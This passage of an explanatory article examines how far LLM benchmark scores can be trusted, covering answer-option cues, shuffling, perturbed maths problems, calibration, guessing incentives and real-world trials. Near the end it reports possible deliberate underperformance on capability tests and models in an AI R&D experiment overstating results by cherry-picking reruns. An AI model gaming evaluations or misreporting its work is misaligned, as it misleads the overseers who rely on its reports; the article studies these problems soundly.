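| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

MMLU-Pro's extra options make blind guessing less successful, but they didn't lower the trained model's score. GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of those options, and they may differ in style from the right answers. In one biology question, for example, the right answer is much longer than the other nine options.

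Shortcuts could raise a mid-range score considerably. We can estimate the effect by replacing the 10% for blind guessing with the trained model's 41% in the correction for guessing. This lowers the corrected score for GPT-4o, which scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, from about 69% to 54%. For a model that scores 90%, the corrected score falls only from 89% to 83%. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that the model uses the cues as well as one trained to do so. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use the cues.

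*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 reasoning models that were shown only the answer options, not the questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. But the models also recalled relevant facts and eliminated options that could not be right.

### Removing the options

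Chandak and colleagues also gave models the question without the options and had a judge model mark the free-form answers against the answer key, as on HLE. They call this method answer matching.

To check the grading, they used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can verify. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

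π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Answer matching with a very small model reached a π of 0.97. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, reached 0.98 with the answer key but only 0.72 when it judged answers without it. Results on a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26. If half of the answers are right, a π of 0.26 means agreement on about 63% of all answers, and a π of 0.97 means agreement on more than 98%.

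Most of the disagreements with multiple choice came from problems where the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer itself. Multiple choice still measures the ability to recognize a right answer, but this is easier than producing one, and people usually ask a chatbot questions without giving it four options.

No program can check free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions, so two of the researchers graded the models' answers against the answer key. The best models used to match answers to the key agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other.

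Many questions can't be used without their options. Some refer to the options directly, as in "Which of the following is correct?", and others have several acceptable answers. The graders found only 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions specific enough to have a unique answer. On those questions, scores fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best of the 17 models scored 60%. Lucky guesses explain part of such a fall. A model that scores 80% with four options would score about 73% after correcting for guessing, so guessing would account for about 7 points of a drop from 80% to 60%, leaving 13 unexplained.

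The rankings changed too. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while some open models fell, including a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies had tuned the models that rose for chat, where there are no options to choose from. Using a different model as the grader did not significantly change the rankings.

With answer matching, unlike multiple choice, a model could get credit by listing several answers, because the grading instructions accept a response that contains more information than the answer key, including other possible answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well the graders resist such tricks.

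### Reordering the options

Shuffling the answer options doesn't make a multiple-choice question harder, as long as no option refers to another by letter. If a model's answer changes after the shuffle, it must have depended partly on the order.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.0% of those from Gemma 4 12B, both small models. To find the cause, the researchers shuffled only the options that the model had already ruled out. This still changed 15.3% of Qwen's answers and 6.0% of Gemma's. A simple preference for certain letters can't explain these changes, since the plausible options kept their positions and letters.

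Reordering the answer options also had more effect than rewording the question in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a test of four open models. On questions with objective answers, the models' consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.94 when the researchers paraphrased the question and 0.49 when they reordered the options.

An exam score can stay the same even when many answers change, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), shuffling the four answer options in medical questions changed every model's average accuracy by less than one point.

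*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a very different result, also on medical questions. GPT-4o mini lost 27 to 45 points when the answer options were shuffled, and it chose the same answer in both orders only slightly more often than chance. This is hard to believe as a general finding, because a model that ignored the content of the options would have scored about 25% before the shuffle, unless it had memorized the letters of the right answers. Memorization is possible with well-known medical exams, but so is a mistake in matching the shuffled options to their letters, so the result needs independent replication.

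The length of the options can also affect scores. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) lengthened right or wrong options without changing their meaning, and the MMLU score of a very small Qwen model varied between 89% and 36%. The higher figure matches GPT-4o's score on the unmodified exam, so the small model was probably using length to choose its answers.

Artificial Analysis now includes a test of this kind, AA-Symmetry, in an index meant mainly for decision models, which choose from fixed options in a single step. The test moves or rewords the options, or negates the question. A model scores 0 on a question if its preferred option changes between versions. Otherwise, its score is 1 minus the amount by which its confidence varies, after a correction for chance. For example, with four options, if a model gives its preferred option a probability of 90% in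 one version and 70% in another, the corrected values are 0.87 and 0.60, and the score is 0.73. On an ordinary exam, the two answers would get the same score.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from the medical exam MedQA and replaced the right option with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The researchers then compared six models' performance on the two versions of those 68 questions.

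The reasoning models' scores fell the least. DeepSeek R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, so the drops suggest pattern matching. However, the altered version is harder because a test-taker has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, whereas on the original they only have to see that one option is better than the rest. Ruling out every option is difficult in medicine, where the second-best treatment is often defensible. The clinician could not confirm the new answer for nearly a third of the sample, which shows how easily this change spoils a question.

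The results would be easier to interpret if doctors took both versions, to show how much the change lowers a competent person's score. The researchers could also add questions on which "none of the other answers" is wrong, since a model that always chose it would have scored 100% on the altered set.

The difference between the reasoning models and the others is still informative because all six models faced the same harder questions. But the size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 68 questions. DeepSeek R1's 9-point drop, for example, is a net loss of six questions, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 19 points.

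### Changing names and numbers

The best-known experiment on rewording is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of GSM8K's school word problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. In other versions, they added extra steps or an irrelevant detail to the problem. The table shows the results for five of the 25 models.

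| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesized that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

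The evidence from changing the names and numbers in questions is weak. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, as large as Phi-3.5-mini's drop. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested 25 models separately and found no significant difference for 21. Three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. It also compared a few models from different families as a group and found some evidence of a general decline.

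The analysts also noticed that the new versions could be harder. In the paper's own example, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template picks a total between 100 and 500. They estimated that numbers closer to the original would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 82.1% to 86.6%. If other templates have the same problem, larger numbers could explain most of that model's drop.

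In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem would solve every version of it, so the variation itself suggests a lack of understanding. This is a strict standard, since people who understand a problem also make arithmetic mistakes.

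Larger numbers seem to explain only part of the drop in Gemma 2 9B's score. Of the calculations in its answers, 98.9% were right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new versions. Over four steps, that difference would lower the score by only about 2 points, but it fell by 8.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8.

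The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write code to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it set up the problems correctly but made arithmetic errors. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the failures of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B than patterns learned from the training data. So Mirzadeh and colleagues were probably right about a few small models, but not about language models in general.

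### Adding irrelevant details

Adding irrelevant details to a question lowers scores by much more than chance would explain, and the statistical critics agree that the drop is significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

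*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such details are not clearly irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released this part of their data, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a detail to each of about 1,000 problems. It then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether a reasonable person might take each detail into account. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 usable details to be truly irrelevant.

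In a problem about counting children, one detail that passed was that "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". One that failed was that officials later confirmed three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the score.

A March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found drops similar to those in the original study when all the details were included. When only the truly irrelevant details were included, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

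Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so better models can't explain why its drop in accuracy nearly vanished. If the new details resemble the original ones, much of the 2024 result reflected ambiguous questions. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of it, because small kiwis still count toward the total and o1-mini's answer was wrong.

The filter could also have kept only details too obviously irrelevant to mislead anyone. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the filtering instead of GPT-5.5, it kept 36% of the details rather than 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 questions, however, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

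### Which changes still affect frontier models

Changing the names and numbers in school mathematics questions no longer seems to lower frontier models' scores. GPT-4o and o1-mini already showed no clear drop in 2024. Adding clearly irrelevant details lowers Claude Opus 4.6's score by at most about 2 points, but ambiguous details still change its answers, as they might change a person's.

Reordering the options changes many answers from small models, but there is little evidence that it changes the overall scores of frontier models. Cues in the options can't add much to scores that are already above 90%, and they can't affect most HLE questions, which have no options.

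Removing the options or replacing the right one with "none of the other answers" is more likely to lower a frontier model's score, because both changes make a question harder even for someone who knows the subject. The drops measured in 2025 came from models that are now well behind the frontier, so they don't show how much GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would lose. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's revised Tier 4 shows that it doesn't need options, at least in mathematics.

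## Repeated attempts, stated confidence and the reward for guessing

Two models can both score 90% on an exam and differ greatly in reliability. One might answer the same 90% of the questions correctly every time and always fail the rest. The other might have a 90% chance on every question. If each model answers every question four times, the first gets all four attempts right on 90% of the questions, and the second on only 66% (0.9⁴). Pass@1 averages over attempts, so both models score 90%. It also gives zero for both a confident wrong answer and an admission that the model doesn't know.

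### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, arranged the prompts in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants with different names, wording or layout. In one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them.

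Each model attempted each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Six right answers give 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. The score for a family, called family pass^4, is the product of the scores for its four prompts. It estimates how often the model would get 16 attempts right in a row, four on each prompt. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts on a family has a pass@1 of 96% on that family but a family pass^4 of only 33%.

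The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The table compares the measured scores with two predictions. One treats all 16 attempts as independent, each succeeding at the model's pass@1 rate. The other uses the measured pass^4 for single prompts and assumes only that failing one prompt doesn't make failure on the other three more likely.

| Model | Pass@1 | Predicted, independent attempts | Predicted, independent prompts | Measured family pass^4 |
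|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

Failures therefore cluster strongly on particular prompts and only weakly within families. If attempts were independent, the average for the top five models would be about 60%. Accounting for repeated failures on the same prompt raises the prediction to 83%, close to the measured 85.8%. A model that fails to count the mugs in one picture will probably fail on that picture again, but it is only slightly more likely than usual to fail on a similar one.

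GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. It has a 97.9% chance of solving a prompt at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of solving it on all four. It fails around 11 of the 544 prompts almost every time, and it hardly ever gets a prompt right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, which looks more like a missing ability than bad luck. This weakens Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that top models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. They base it on the models almost always getting at least one of a family's 16 attempts right, but a model that always solves three of the family's four prompts and never the fourth also meets that standard.

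Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Either it is harder than it looks or something is wrong with it. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of models had failed, and such a filter tends to select faulty questions, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Their audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed an earlier check by human solvers. They found few signs of remaining errors, but a single wrong answer key reduces a whole family's score to zero, or close to it. GPT-6.2 Astra's entire shortfall of 7.6 points amounts to about ten families.

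People also make mistakes on these prompts. Four people without tools tried each family's original prompt, typically taking about a minute, and answered correctly 90.8% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved. If mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Nobody has measured how people do on whole families, so the results show that the models are imperfect but not that they are less reliable than people.

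### Errors in reading images

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, although only 58% of the prompts include one. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share from misread images at 72%.

Longer reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. If the model has misread the picture, it reasons from the wrong facts. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual prompts (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical ones (76%) across the full set of candidate prompts.

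The well-known exams would barely register this weakness. MMLU and GPQA contain no images, and few of HLE's questions need one.

### How calibration error works

A user can live with an unreliable model more easily if it gives warning of its mistakes. HLE's makers therefore ask for a confidence with each answer and calculate the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The software sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

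RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n/N) × (a − c)² )

The sum runs over the bins. For each bin, n is the number of answers, a is the share that are right and c is the average confidence. N is the total number of answers.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins:

| Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 30 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
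| 50 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The sum is 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.109, and its square root gives a calibration error of 33%. The ordinary weighted average of the gaps is 31 points. The RMS figure is higher because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

When Phan and colleagues released HLE, the models they tested had calibration errors above 80%. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. This root-mean-square error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 92%, and probably close to that.

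A model's calibration error can fall even if the model gets no better at judging its own answers. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 87% if it gets 3% of the questions right, 44% if it gets 46% right, and zero if it gets 90% right. The top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39%, which fits a model that states about 94% confidence on every answer. Most of the fall in calibration error since GPT-4o could therefore come from more right answers rather than lower stated confidence.

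Models with similar accuracy make a better comparison. The second- and third-place models both score about 46.5%, but one has a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%. The better-calibrated model's average confidence is at most 67%, while the other's figures are consistent with stating about 97% confidence on almost every question. Further down the ranking, one model has 20% accuracy and a calibration error of 34%, and another has 22% accuracy and an error of 72%. Wrong answer keys inflate these errors, but they affect every model on the exam and can't explain gaps this wide.

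A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. Suppose two models each get half the questions right. The first states 50% confidence every time, so its calibration error is zero, but a user learns nothing about which answers to trust. The second states 90% on every right answer and 10% on every wrong one. Its calibration error is 10%, but a user could use its stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

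The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the two models score 0.25 and 0.01. Exam leaderboards rarely report Brier scores.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that exam marking helps them persist. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

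If a right answer scores one mark and anything else scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose one that guesses instead of answering "I don't know".

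The remedy is an old one from human exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. On a four-option question, a penalty of 1/3 gives a threshold of 25%, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. If the test-taker answers every question, this score equals the score under the correction for guessing.

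Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it, as a student would. They want existing exams to adopt this rule because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. Artificial Analysis has done something similar by adding an option to decline on HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions, but only in its index for decision models.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, added experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One compared two small OpenAI models:

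| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No penalty, always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty, always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models see only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 and GPT-5-mini −5. The lead in accuracy came from o4-mini's guessing, since GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher once both models were told to guess.

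Another experiment tried to reduce hallucinations by having a model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. With ordinary marking, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The pattern was similar for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

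These experiments show that accuracy can favor the wrong model or method, but not how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from exam marking. There is some evidence that training with the same kind of marking does harm. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that rewarding a model only for right answers often worsens its calibration and makes it give more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. Adding a Brier score to the reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

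Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a stated penalty also makes the exam less like ordinary use. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model that follows a stated threshold might still guess when unsure if nobody gives one. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a wrong guess matters less in a pub quiz than in a question about a drug dose.

### AA-Omniscience

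AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers separately from refusals to guess. It reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40, its accuracy is 50% and its hallucination rate is 20% (10 out of 50).

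In April 2026, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57%, according to the website Live in the Future. But on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer rather than none nearly nine times out of ten, so about 38% of all its responses must have been wrong.

Artificial Analysis has since released version 1.1, which removes questions that were public or had become too easy, adds new ones and corrects ambiguous or faulty ones. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2% on this version, the lowest of any model that gets at least 45% of the questions right. The rate is a share of the questions the model didn't get right, so with an accuracy of at least 45%, at most 2.3% of all its responses were wrong (0.042 × 55). When it gave an answer instead of abstaining, it was right about 95% of the time, compared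 with about 60% for GPT-5.5. The two models took different versions of the test, but the change of questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The hallucination rate can mislead when it is reported without accuracy. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%, while a model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the last has a rate of 100%, though most users would much prefer the second model.

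Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. If a model gets half of 100 questions right and almost none wrong, one more right answer adds 0.1 points to the index. One more wrong answer raises its hallucination rate by 2 points (1 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right), which lowers the index by 0.1 points. For this model, a wrong answer therefore cancels out about one right answer, and guessing helps only when the model is more than 50% confident. At higher accuracy, a wrong answer lowers the index more, because the hallucination rate is calculated over fewer questions.

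### Whether stated confidence reflects what a model knows

The confidence a model states on HLE doesn't affect its accuracy score, and the model may give a similar number regardless of the question. Some entries seem to do this, stating about 97% on almost everything. Declining to answer is a stronger test of a model's confidence because it changes the score.

By that test, some models have usable information about their own knowledge. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 43% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. When it had to guess, it answered nearly all the questions it had declined, but its score rose only 5.8 points, so it got roughly 9% of them right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also found that when a model attempted a question several times, giving more weight to answers with higher stated confidence improved accuracy, which wouldn't work if the confidence levels were arbitrary.

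The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment declined more questions as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Verbal hedging is also hard to interpret without data on right answers, because it is a useful warning only if models hedge less when they are right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure hedging in right answers.

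Instead of relying on a model's stated confidence, testers can also check whether its answers agree across attempts. This works when a model guesses a different birthday each time. It works less well when a model misreads a picture the same way on every attempt, and such errors may be hardest to detect in the most consistent models. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on the easy prompts were repeated across attempts.

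## Do exam scores predict performance outside the exam?

Few people need a model that answers exam questions. People use a score on GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to predict how well the model will do other tasks, such as advising a patient, planning an experiment or writing a report. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how closely exam scores correlate with performance on those tasks.

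### One factor behind many benchmarks

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A single underlying quantity, called a general factor, accounted for 65.6% of the differences between models' scores. The tests' average correlation with this factor was 0.81.

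*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the factor's share at 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The usual figure for people taking intelligence tests is 40% to 60%. The share is probably higher for models because they differ much more than people do, from small ones that run on a laptop to the largest frontier models.

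If an exam and a job share only the factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. With a loading of 0.81 for the exam and a hypothetical 0.5 for the job, the correlation is about 0.41, and exam scores explain only 16% of the variance in the models' job performance. Nobody knows the real loading for most jobs, because researchers rarely test dozens of models on the same job.

A common factor also doesn't show that exam skill causes other skills. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet read better, because they tend to be older. Similarly, larger language models trained on more text are better at law, coding and translation, even if none of these skills helps with the others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors rather than one, for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct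 validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Size explained only about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, so other differences in training must matter too.

If exam skill doesn't cause the other skills, training on exam-like questions may not improve them.

The correlation is also weaker among models of similar ability. If an exam has a correlation of 0.8 with some other skill across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.4 among top models whose exam scores are a third as spread out. So an exam that is a good guide to whether a frontier model will beat a small one can still be a poor guide to which of two frontier models to use. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-6 Astra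 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Some abilities may not follow the common factor at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a coding test. But some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models, too few for a reliable estimate. *DEPART* (2026), which tested models in many languages, found that strength in mathematics didn't carry over to common sense or to working out what a pronoun refers to. It concluded that a single score for "multilingual reasoning" is misleading.

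### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Exams are often said to test "reasoning" or "expert knowledge", but their makers don't always show that they measure these things. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences established this, which is called construct validity. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. About 27% chose questions because they were easy to obtain, as MMLU did.

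Existing questions reused for convenience can have hidden limits that come from their original purpose. Problems in the AIME, a school mathematics competition, use numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it would do on the same problems with awkward numbers.

Psychologists check construct validity by testing whether scores on tests of the same ability correlate (convergent validity), and whether they correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard to establish when one factor explains most of the differences between models. If a "reasoning" exam ranks models in nearly the same order as a vocabulary test, the ranking can't show that the exam measures reasoning.

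Correlations between benchmarks also can't show how well a model performs on work that no benchmark covers, so researchers have to measure that work directly.

### Virology questions and a real laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It is meant to measure practical know-how that is hard to find in textbooks. Expert virologists who could search the web averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts.

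This result worried people who study biological weapons, because a model that can troubleshoot an experiment might help a beginner carry one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

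The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. With so few successes, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, so AI help could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

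The two results are compatible. The exam shows that a model can answer an expert's question once someone has described the problem well. A novice may miss the problem, describe it badly, or understand the advice and still contaminate the sample. The researchers also point out that written benchmarks don't test hands-on skill.

An exam like this works best as an early warning of dangerous capabilities. A high score shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, which is a good reason to add safeguards or run a more expensive test, but it doesn't show how much harm a user could do with the model. But developers can't simply wait for trial results. This trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results came out the following February, when newer models were already in use. The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who could probably make better use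 of a model's answers.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the model may have refused some questions, the tester may have used a poor setup, or the model might have underperformed on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and judged it unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

### Medical advice with and without a human user

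In medicine, models that did very well on their own have done poorly when members of the public used them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose the right kind of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

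| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question.

In the transcripts, people often left out details when they typed in their symptoms, whereas the models tested alone had received the full scenario. The model still mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. More information was lost afterwards, when many users left that condition out of their answer, perhaps because the model had offered several and they couldn't tell which was right.

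These models date from 2024. A newer one may ask better questions and give a clearer answer, which would help with both problems. But a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that it had improved in these ways, because exam questions include all the symptoms and only the model's own answer is graded.

### Original research

Two experiments from 2026 support the HLE makers' warning that a high score doesn't show an ability to do research.

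*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way to train language models. The target was a method in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper published too late for the tested models to have seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and analyze the results.

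Neither model's method came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results by rerunning almost identical experiments and keeping the best outcome, which makes a useless method look good. If each run's score varies at random, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A model can't make this kind of error on an exam, because its answers are graded against a key.

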